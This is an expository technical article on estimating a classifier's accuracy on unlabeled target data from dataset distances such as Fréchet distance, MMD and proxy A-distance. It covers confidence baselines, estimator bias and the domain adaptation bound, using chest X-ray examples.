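# Predicting a Classifier's Accuracy on Unlabeled Data from Dataset Distances and Meta-Regression

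## What is being predicted, and from what information?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Computing accuracy requires the correct class, or label, of every test input, but often nobody has recorded these labels. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) named the task of estimating a classifier's accuracy on an unlabeled dataset automatic model evaluation, or AutoEval. One family of methods measures how far the unlabeled dataset is from the training data and converts that distance into a predicted accuracy.

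A typical case is a hospital that receives a chest X-ray classifier trained elsewhere. *NeuroPlast* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, reports that a network trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou reached 97.9% accuracy within that collection but 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. In the second collection, it correctly identified 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but only 59.4% of the healthy X-rays. The researchers could calculate these figures because the second collection had labels. A hospital without labels would have the network's outputs but couldn't check how many were correct.

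The hospital also could not just subtract a standard number of points from the network's accuracy. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) reports losses of only 0.9 to 2.7 points when X-ray models moved to other institutions, but it measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The two results are probably closer than they look, since the Guangzhou network's AUROC on the foreign images was still 0.949. A network can still rank patients well but lose 18 points of accuracy because its cut-off no longer fits. Regulators also have an interest in how a model will perform at a new site. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) argues that unusually low or high performance there could point to unidentified risks.

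### Source, target and shift

The source is the labeled data distribution on which the classifier was trained, here the Guangzhou X-rays. The target is the new, unlabeled distribution on which somebody wants to know its accuracy. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. For a dataset of $M$ examples with true classes $y_i$ and predicted classes $\hat{y}_i$, accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

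where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy drop is $a_S - a_T$, source accuracy minus target accuracy. Since $a_S$ is known, a prediction of the drop is also a prediction of the target accuracy.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, divide shifts by their cause. A natural shift comes from a difference in how people collected the data, such as a different camera, hospital or website. A synthetic shift comes from a program that alters existing images, for instance by blurring them. The altered images keep their original labels, so a researcher can make hundreds of shifted datasets with known accuracies at almost no cost. People usually care about natural shifts, but labeling that data costs money.

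Detecting a shift in the data is much easier than knowing how much it lowers a classifier's accuracy. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from two large systems. Their pneumonia classifiers did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons. The other two comparisons both used data from Indiana, which included just 39 pneumonia cases, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. Even so, showing that the data differ does not show that the classifier does worse on them.

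### What the predictor may use

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) allow the predictor to use the classifier itself, labeled source data that the classifier did not train on, and unlabeled target data, but not target labels. The classifier stays fixed because the aim is to measure its accuracy before any attempt to improve it. Source and target normally share the same classes. If they don't, a predictor will still return a meaningless number.

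This information alone does not determine the classifier's accuracy on the target data. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source distribution and the unlabeled target distribution determine target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines how target labels depend on target inputs. In their example, the inputs of two classes form two overlapping bell curves, and the left-hand curve is larger in the target than in the source. Label shift could explain this, with the left-hand class becoming more common while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. So could covariate shift, in which more inputs fall on the left but the chance of each class at any given input value is unchanged. Both explanations fit the available data exactly, but they give the classifier different error rates. Every method in this field therefore relies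 on an assumption about the shift, even if the assumption is unstated.

A method that learns from synthetic shifts needs no labels beyond those in the source data, since it copies the source labels to the shifted examples. But whoever chooses the blurs and rotations is guessing what the target data will look like. Garg and colleagues object that this knowledge may not be available before deployment.

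### Two tasks and how to score them

"Predicting accuracy" can mean two tasks, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation. Dataset-centric evaluation estimates one fixed model's accuracy on many target datasets, while model-centric evaluation ranks many models on one target dataset. The invented numbers below show the difference. Each cell after the first row gives true accuracy, then predicted accuracy, in percent.

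| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (true only) | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Target 1 | 82 / 79 | 80 / 80 | 77 / 81 |
| Target 2 | 74 / 72 | 71 / 73 | 70 / 75 |
| Target 3 | 61 / 57 | 59 / 58 | 55 / 60 |
| Target 4 | 50 / 49 | 47 / 51 | 46 / 52 |

The columns hold the first job. For $n$ predictions $\hat{a}_j$ of true accuracies $a_j$, the two usual measures of error are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

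$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\hat{a}_j - a_j|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{a}_j - a_j)^2}.$$

Model B's predictions miss by 0, 2, 1 and 4 points, which gives an MAE of 1.75 and an RMSE of 2.29. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives the 4-point miss more weight.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors and compares orderings. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

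$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between an item's true rank and its predicted rank. Down every column of the table $\rho$ is 1, since the predictions put the four targets in the right order for each model. Across every row it is −1. On Target 1 the true order is A, B, C and the predicted order is C, B, A, so the rank differences are 2, 0 and 2, and the formula gives 1 − 48/24. Kendall's rank correlation, another common choice, counts the pairs that both orderings place the same way round, and here too the answer is −1.

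This invented predictor estimates accuracy well but ranks the models as badly as possible. Its average error over the twelve cells is about 3 points. The best and worst models are only 4 to 6 points apart on any target, so a modest bias that differs from model to model is enough to reverse their order. Anyone who used these predictions to pick a model would pick C, the worst one, every time.

Source accuracy has the opposite problem. When it is used as the prediction for every target, it ranks the three models correctly on all four targets, but its predictions are off by about 23 points on average. Each model also gets the same prediction for every target, so source accuracy cannot rank the targets.

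### The baselines that a distance has to beat

The first baseline uses source accuracy as the prediction, $\hat{a}_T = a_S$. People do this implicitly when they quote a benchmark score for a deployed system. Guillory and colleagues measured the baseline's error for a dozen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The average error was 23 points on natural shifts and 33 on synthetic ones. It was 87 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them.

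The other baselines use confidence. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence $c(x)$ on an input $x$ is the highest of these. Average confidence (AC) takes the mean over the target and treats it as the accuracy:

$$\hat{a}_T = \text{AC}_T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c(x_i).$$

Average confidence would equal accuracy for a perfectly calibrated classifier, which is correct on, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Neural networks are often overconfident, and more so after a shift. Suppose Model A in the table has an average confidence of 94% on the source, where its accuracy is 90%, and 80% on Target 2, where its accuracy is 74%. Average confidence is then four points too high on the source and six points too high on Target 2.

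The difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed, corrects for overconfidence that was already present on the source:

$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T, \qquad \hat{a}_T = a_S - \text{DoC}.$$

For Model A the difference is 14 points, so the prediction is 76%. The remaining two-point error arises because overconfidence grew from four points on the source to six on the target. DoC would have been exact if overconfidence had stayed constant. Used directly like this, DoC needs no fitting on shifted data, but it can also replace a distance as the input to a regressor.

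Another method estimates accuracy by counting the inputs on which the classifier's confidence is high. Deng and Zheng tried this with a fixed threshold, and the results depended heavily on its value. At 0.7, the RMSE was 1.49 points over three sets of natural photographs and 18.11 over two sets of digits. At 0.9, it rose to 6.96 and 25.59. Without target labels, there is no way to tell which threshold works better.

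Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, takes the threshold from the source. It sets $t$ so that the share of held-out source examples with a score above $t$ equals source accuracy, then applies the same $t$ to the target:

$$\hat{a}_T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) > t].$$

The score $s$ can be the confidence or the negative entropy, which is high when most of the probability is on one class. For Model A, the threshold is set so that 90% of source examples score above it. If 73% of the examples in Target 2 score above it, ATC predicts 73% accuracy, one percentage point below the true accuracy.

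ATC is a strong baseline. Garg and colleagues first applied temperature scaling, which rescales the networks' outputs with one constant fitted on source data. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC with negative entropy then had an MAE of 0.80 points, compared with 6.02 for average confidence. ATC did much worse when the target classes contained kinds of object that were missing from the source. On one such test, which groups ImageNet's non-living things into 26 classes, its error was 18.26 points, though every other method Garg and colleagues tried did worse.

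A score that does one of the two jobs well may do the other poorly, and real scores show this as clearly as the invented table does. Deng and colleagues tested ATC and average energy, a score computed from a network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. For the first job they report $R^2$, the share of the variation in true accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to the score, and for the second they report Spearman's $\rho$. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

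| Score | One model, many targets ($R^2$) | Many models, one target ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.409 (ConvNeXt, corrupted ImageNet) | 0.994 (ImageNet-V2) |
| ATC | 0.902 (mean of three networks, CIFAR-10) | 0.220 (CIFAR-10 with heavy noise) |
| Average energy | 0.976 (DenseNet, corrupted ImageNet) | −0.230 (ImageNet-V2) |

These are the extreme entries, and the two columns use different targets, so some of the contrast comes from the data. ATC also does worse with ConvNeXt than with DenseNet, which gives 0.977 on the same corrupted images. But average energy tracks DenseNet's accuracy almost perfectly across dozens of corruptions, and it is close to useless for choosing a network on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. Success at tracking one network's accuracy across corruptions is therefore no evidence that a method can choose between networks.

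### From a dataset to a predicted accuracy

A distance-based predictor uses the classifier to convert every image into a feature vector, usually the numbers in its penultimate layer. The space of these vectors is the classifier's feature space. A formula compares the source vectors with the target vectors and returns a description of the target, in the simplest case a single distance $d$. An accuracy regressor then converts this description into a predicted accuracy, for example $\hat{a}_T = w_0 + w_1 d$. To find $w_0$ and $w_1$, researchers make many synthetically shifted copies of labeled source data. Each copy, called a sample set, provides one data point with a known distance and a known accuracy. Together the sample sets form a meta-dataset, and the shifts used to make them are called fitting shifts. For a new target, the user computes the distance and puts it into the fitted equation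 to get the predicted accuracy.

Dataset distance can predict accuracy only if the two change together, and they need not. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru et al., 2026) gives an extreme counterexample using two chest X-ray classifiers. Each has 1,024 features and a last layer that turns them into 18 outputs, so the features can change in many directions without affecting any output. Shifting the features along one of these directions changed no output by more than a rounding error. However, a test based on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between average feature vectors, detected the shift in all six trials.

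That was an artificial intervention, but Deng and Zheng found a milder version in ordinary photographs. They trained their classifier on COCO, which contains cluttered everyday scenes. The Caltech test set shows prominent objects on plain backgrounds, which makes it easy to classify but also puts it far from COCO in feature space. A linear regressor using distance alone predicted 79.77% accuracy, but the true accuracy was 93.40%.

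## How is the distance between two unlabeled datasets computed?

The poor Caltech prediction was based on a Fréchet distance, one of several measures of how far apart two datasets are. Most of these measures reduce each set of $d$-dimensional feature vectors to a summary, such as its average, and compare the two summaries.

Much of the research on computing these distances comes from image generation, where researchers use the Fréchet distance to measure how closely generated images resemble real ones. They usually take the features from one fixed network, Inception, and call the result the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To predict accuracy, Deng and Zheng instead take the features from the classifier they want to evaluate, so the same two datasets can be close together for one classifier and far apart for another.

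### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarizes each dataset by the mean of its feature vectors, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Deng and Zheng compute

$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_S - \mu_T\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance, and the formula simplifies to $(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2 + (\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2$. Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The squared distance is then 1 + 1 = 2, half from the change in the mean and half from the change in spread.

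Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for two Gaussian distributions (bell curves in $d$ dimensions), this number is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences between datasets when their features aren't Gaussian. For example, a feature might equal −1 for half the source images and 1 for the other half, but follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the target. The Fréchet distance would be zero even though the two distributions are very different. This is a practical concern because Chen and colleagues cite evidence that image features from Inception form several clusters.

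Papers differ on whether to square the mean term. Deng and Zheng square it, but Guillory and colleagues print a formula that leaves it unsquared. The covariance term is the same in both. With means 0 and 1 in the example above, both versions give 2. With means 0 and 3, the squared version gives 10 and the unsquared version gives 4. The unsquared version also adds a length to a squared length, so the balance between its two terms depends on the units of the features. Distances from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even for the same network and images.

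The formula uses only $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ from the source, so a developer could compute these once and send them with the classifier. A hospital could then measure the distance between its own data and the training data without receiving any of the training X-rays.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages only, but it can first map each feature vector to a longer one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation*, give the usual estimate for source vectors $x_i$ and target vectors $z_j$:

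$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\Phi(z_j) \right\|_{\mathcal{H}}^2.$$

The mapping $\Phi$ may produce infinitely many numbers, so nobody computes it directly. Multiplying out the square leaves only products of mapped vectors, and a kernel function $k(x,z)$ gives the value of each product:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n_S^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{n_T^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(z_j,z_{j'}) - \frac{2}{n_Sn_T}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j).$$

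The kernel measures similarity, so the formula adds the average similarity within each dataset and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,z) = \exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2h^2)$. With this kernel and enough examples, the estimate responds to any difference between the two distributions. The user has to choose the bandwidth $h$, which sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If the datasets in the one-feature example above follow bell curves, MMD is 0.40 with $h = 1$ and 0.10 with $h = 10$.

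Guillory and colleagues use a much simpler version in accuracy prediction. They leave out the mapping and take the length of the difference between the two average feature vectors:

$$\text{MMD}_{\text{linear}} = \left\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_j z_j \right\|.$$

This is the square root of the first term of the Fréchet distance. In the one-feature example it is 1, and it would stay at 1 no matter how much the target's spread grew. When a paper reports results for "MMD", the version it used matters because the simple one cannot detect a shift that leaves the average feature vector unchanged.

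### Proxy A-distance and AUC

A different approach is to train a second classifier, called a domain discriminator, to tell source examples from target examples. If it does well, the datasets are far apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. They label every source example 0 and every target example 1, train the discriminator on part of this combined dataset, and measure its error $e$ on the rest. The discriminator is either a linear one, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary, or a small neural network. The proxy A-distance is

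$$d_A = 2(1-2e).$$

An error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect discriminator gives 2. The formula approximates a theoretical distance that appears in bounds on a classifier's error on the target data.

The discriminator's error must be measured on examples it did not train on. A linear discriminator with 2,048 features can almost always separate 2,000 training examples perfectly, so its training error would give a distance of 2 even if both datasets came from the same distribution. Guillory and colleagues train linear discriminators on 40% of each dataset, tune their settings on another 10%, and measure the error on the remaining half.

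The relative sizes of the datasets also affect the distance. If 9,000 held-out examples come from the source and 1,000 from the target, a discriminator that labels every example "source" has an error of 10%, which would give a distance of 1.6 even without any shift. The theoretical formula that Ganin and colleagues start from avoids this problem by using separate error rates for source and target. Taking equal numbers of examples from both also avoids it.

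Random variation in the held-out error $e$ also changes the distance by four times as much. With 1,000 held-out examples and no shift, the standard error of $e$ is about 1.6 percentage points, so the distance will typically be within about 0.06 of zero and will sometimes be negative.

A bigger problem is that the distance cannot exceed 2. The table below shows how the distance between two bell curves with standard deviation 1 changes as their means move apart, assuming the best possible discriminator and no sampling error.

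| Gap between means | Fréchet distance | Simple MMD | Proxy A-distance | Discriminator AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.37 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.91 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.000 |

Increasing the gap from 4 to 8 quadruples the Fréchet distance but adds only 0.09 to the proxy A-distance. Once the discriminator is nearly perfect, the proxy A-distance barely distinguishes a moderate shift from a huge one. This can happen in practice. Zech and colleagues' network almost never misidentified the hospital system, so the proxy A-distance between the two large systems would be almost 2.

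The last column is the discriminator's AUC. This is the same measure as the AUROC in the X-ray studies, but with target and source examples instead of diseased and healthy cases. It requires no cut-off between "target" and "source" and does not depend on how many examples come from each dataset. It still levels off, but at 1 instead of 2.

### Sliced Wasserstein and Mahalanobis distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions by projecting all feature vectors onto a random line, sorting the source and target values separately, and pairing them in order. If the sorted values are 0, 1 and 2 for the source and 1, 3 and 5 for the target, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the mean of their squares is 4.67. Averaging this mean over many random lines gives the squared distance. Unlike the Fréchet distance, the sliced Wasserstein distance can distinguish two clumps from one bell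 curve with the same mean and covariance.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector $z$ lies from the source mean, relative to how much the source varies in that direction:

$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_S)^\top \Sigma_S^{-1}(z-\mu_S)}.$$

A change of 1 counts as 10 along a feature whose standard deviation is 0.1, but as 0.1 along a feature whose standard deviation is 10. To get the distance to a whole target dataset, one can set $z$ to the target mean or average the distance over all target examples. The formula needs the inverse of the source covariance matrix, which does not exist if there are fewer source examples than features. Even with somewhat more examples, the inverse can be very inaccurate, because directions in which the source happens to vary little get very large weights.

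### What changes the number when the data stay the same

All of these distances also depend on choices unrelated to the shift, such as which layer supplies the features. In Badea and colleagues' X-ray example, the shift was easy to detect in the features, but a distance computed from the outputs would have been practically zero.

Image preparation also affects the distance. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common software libraries resize images differently, and often incorrectly, which can lead to vastly different FID scores. If different programs resize the source and target images, part of the measured distance will come from the resizing.

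Some of these distances depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying every penultimate feature by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, but it makes the squared Fréchet distance 100 times as large and the simple MMD 10 times as large. The Mahalanobis distance does not change, and neither does the proxy A-distance with an ideal discriminator, although scale may affect a real discriminator through its training settings. Scale is not a problem for a regressor fitted for a single classifier, because it is the same for every dataset, but it becomes a problem when comparing classifiers.

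The Fréchet distance computed from a finite number of images is too large on average. Even if the source and target distributions are identical, the sample covariance will differ a little from the true one, and these differences increase the computed distance. The covariance matrix of $d$ features has about $d^2/2$ separate entries, so the small errors add up. Chen and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian features with a known source distribution, the bias can grow as fast as $d^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of target examples. When the features are independent with variance 1 and there is no shift, the main term of their expansion is $d(d+1)/(4n)$. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, this term is about 21, although the true distance is 0.

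In their simulations with 5,000 features, 100,000 examples and a true distance of 5, the ordinary estimate averaged 37.9. Its standard deviation over 50 repetitions was only 0.014, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the error.

The bias is smaller for real image features, most likely because they vary little in most directions. Chen and colleagues measured it for seven image generators trained on ImageNet, using estimates from 300,000 images as the reference. With Inception features, the average error was 3.59 at 10,000 images and 0.63 at 50,000. Even 0.63 is considerable, since *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) reports a total FID of only 4.33 for StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces. With features from two other image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, the errors at 50,000 images were 6.94 and 0.23. These errors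 are in each network's own units, so they do not show which network gives the better measurement.

Using the same number of images for every dataset helps but does not remove the bias. Chong and Forsyth found that FID rises in a nearly straight line with $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of generated images, and that the slope differs between generators. They trained two generators with the same architecture, and which one scored better depended on $N$. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) reports the same pattern for audio, with slopes that depend on both the test set and the network that produces the features. *HistoFID* (2026), which compares tissue-image networks that produce 512 to 2,048 features, matches sample sizes to control for the bias. By Chong and Forsyth's argument, matching can correct only for the part of the bias that the compared datasets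 share.

In accuracy prediction, the target dataset takes the place of the generator. A corruption that makes the features vary less will also reduce the bias, so the distances for two shifted datasets of equal size can be wrong by different amounts. Unequal sizes probably cause larger errors. If a regressor is trained on sample sets of 10,000 images and the target has only 1,000, the target's distance will be too large and the predicted accuracy too low. However, Deng and Zheng found that their linear regressor gave fairly stable results when they changed the size of the sample sets, so the effect may not always be serious.

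The straight-line pattern can also be used to correct the bias. One version computes the distance once from a third of the images and once from the other two thirds, then doubles the second result and subtracts the first. Suppose the true distance is 4 and the bias is 36,000 divided by the number of images. With 10,000 and 20,000 images, the estimates are 7.6 and 5.8, and 2 × 5.8 − 7.6 gives 4. Chong and Forsyth instead fit a line through 15 estimates and extend it to an infinite number of images. They call the resulting value FID∞. Chen and colleagues tested this and two methods of their own, one that also removes the next term of the bias and another, RTD, that estimates the terms of the bias directly. The table gives the average errors for Inception features.

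| Images | Ordinary estimate | FID∞ | Second-order correction | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

FID∞ removes most of the error even at 10,000 images, whereas RTD is the best method at 50,000 but useless at 10,000. A correction can also overshoot. In the simulation with 5,000 features, straight-line extrapolation gave an average distance of −9.1, although a true distance cannot be negative. Once the features are available, even the slowest of these methods takes about two seconds for 50,000 images, so there is little reason not to try one. Correcting the distance is harder when the target dataset has fewer images than features, because the theory behind the extrapolation assumes a larger dataset.

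The simple MMD has a milder version of the same problem. If the source mean is known and there is no shift, the expected squared distance is the sum of the feature variances divided by $n$. For 2,048 features with variance 1 and 1,000 target images, that is about 2.05, which makes the distance about 1.4. The bias in the squared distance grows with $d$ instead of $d^2$. For the squared kernel version, averaging only over pairs of different examples removes the bias, though individual estimates still vary.

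A more flexible discriminator can find differences that a simpler one misses. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 in both datasets, but its standard deviation is 1 in the source and 2 in the target. A linear discriminator can place only one cut-off on this feature, and the best one gives a proxy A-distance of 0.32. A discriminator with two cut-offs, which can classify values far from zero as target, gives 0.65 on the same data. With few training examples the effect can reverse, because a flexible discriminator may memorize them and then do worse on the held-out half. Proxy A-distances are therefore comparable only if the discriminators have the same design and similar amounts of training data.

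A target that lacks some of the source classes will look shifted even if the images in the remaining classes are unchanged. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for healthy X-rays and 4 for pneumonia, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The source contains equal numbers of each, and the target contains only pneumonia cases. The overall mean rises from 2 to 4 and the standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 1, which gives a Fréchet distance of 5.5. The best linear discriminator gives a proxy A-distance of about 0.95. But a classifier with a cut-off at 2 is 97.7% accurate on both datasets. A change in class proportions has a similar but smaller effect.

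Guillory and colleagues handle missing classes by computing the distance only from source images whose classes also occur in the target. One of their targets, a set of video frames, covers just 30 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so without this step much of the distance could come from the 970 missing ones. However, they know which classes each test set contains, and a hospital with unlabeled X-rays may not. The classifier's predictions could be used to estimate which classes are present. Yang and colleagues do something similar when they train a network to adapt to new data, using guessed target labels to compare the source and target class by class. These guesses get worse as accuracy falls, so the correction is least reliable on the targets where an accurate distance would be most useful.

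## Why should distance say anything about accuracy?

A dataset can be far from the training data without being harder to classify, for example if it contains only pneumonia cases. The usual argument that distance should still track accuracy comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to make a classifier trained on one distribution work on another. A theorem from that field gives an upper bound on a classifier's target error in terms of its source error and a distance between the two distributions. Deng and Zheng cite this theorem as the theoretical basis for predicting accuracy from the Fréchet distance.

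### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider problems with two classes and a fixed collection $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all linear ones. They write $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for the source and target errors of a classifier $h$, and prove that every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

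The middle term contains a divergence, which measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from source to target:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\right|.$$

If two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on 5% of source inputs and 45% of target inputs, and no other pair's disagreement rate changes more, half the divergence is 0.40. Counting disagreements requires no labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error $\epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$ of the best joint classifier $h^*$, the member of $\mathcal{H}$ that minimizes this sum.

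The proof uses $h^*$ as a stand-in for the true labels. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher than their rate of disagreement on the source, by the definition of the divergence. Whenever they disagree on a source input, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

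Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published an earlier version in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It assumes that source and target share one labeling rule, and it uses the full value of a simpler divergence, which the proxy A-distance approximates. The 2010 version uses a divergence based on pairs of classifiers instead, because its proof compares the regions where two classifiers disagree.

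A developer can measure the source error and estimate the divergence from unlabeled data, but $\lambda$ includes the target error of $h^*$, which nobody can compute without target labels. Deng and Zheng expect $\lambda$ to be negligible and note that it does not depend on which classifier is under test. But it does depend on the target, so it can differ between the datasets whose accuracies they want to predict. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues concede that one can construct a labeling rule that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ matches on the source but none matches on the target. They believe, but do not prove, that realistic problems rarely look like that.

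### A limit is not an estimate

The bound also holds with source and target swapped, so target error lies within $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$ of source error. If both terms are small, accuracy cannot change much, but if the divergence is large, accuracy may fall sharply, stay the same or improve. Regression works only if datasets at the same distance have roughly the same accuracy, which is a much stronger condition than the bound guarantees.

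In practice the limit is also very loose. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabeled examples of each distribution adds a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ measures the flexibility of $\mathcal{H}$ (its VC dimension) and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For linear classifiers on 2,048 features, $v$ is 2,049. With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the term is about 3.9, although an error can never exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 127 million examples from each distribution.

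The theorem also doesn't mention the Fréchet distance or MMD. Ben-David and colleagues point out in the 2006 paper that even the proxy A-distance gives no valid bound, because a trained discriminator may not be the best one possible and can therefore make the divergence look too small. The support for Deng and Zheng's method is empirical. Across their sample sets, which they made by replacing backgrounds and transforming images, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy was −0.91 for a ResNet-50 network, −0.942 for DenseNet-121 and −0.947 for VGG-16. These correlations are strong, but they describe only the shifts that Deng and Zheng chose to make.

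An experiment in the 2006 paper already shows similar distances going with very different errors. Ben-David and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on about 2,500 words from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With 200 features made by random projection, the proxy A-distance was 0.223 and the target error 56.1%. With 200 features from a method designed for adaptation, the distance was 0.211 and the error 21.6%. The bound can accommodate this, since the random features also fitted the source data much worse, but the distance alone gives no hint of it. The original three million features put the two kinds of text at a distance of 1.796, close to the maximum of 2, and the error was still only 25.3%. (The paper's prose ranks the random features above the original ones, which contradicts its own table.)

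### Equal distances, unequal accuracies

An example with two features shows the problem. Suppose the source contains two equally common classes. The first feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, centered at +2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class. The second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. The classifier ignores it and predicts "positive" whenever the first feature is above 0. It is wrong only when an example falls more than two standard deviations from its class center toward the other class, so its accuracy is 97.7%.

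Suppose we now add 2 to the second feature of every example and keep the labels. The mean moves by 2 and the covariance stays the same, so the squared Fréchet distance is $2^2 = 4$. The classifier does not use this feature, so its accuracy is still 97.7%.

Adding 2 to the first feature instead also gives a squared distance of 4, but it moves the class centers to 4 and 0. The classifier then gets almost every positive example right and exactly half of the negative ones, so its accuracy falls to 75.0%. The table shows three more cases.

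| Change from source to target | Squared Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second feature moves by 2 | 4 | 97.7% |
| First feature moves by 2 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Both features move by 1.41 | 4 | 86.0% |
| Classes move apart, to +4.12 and −4.12 | 4 | over 99.9% |
| Inputs stay the same, labels swap | 0 | 2.3% |

The distance measures how far the data moved but not whether they moved toward the classifier's boundary, along it or away from it. It can even rank the shifts in the wrong order. A linear discriminator gives a proxy A-distance of 1.37 for the harmless shift in the second feature and only 0.68 for the shift in the first, because the two classes are already spread out along the first feature, which hides part of the change. These results are consistent with the theorem. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all linear classifiers on the two features, then for the harmless shift half the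 divergence is 0.68 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, so the bound allows an error of up to 75%, while the actual error is 2.3%.

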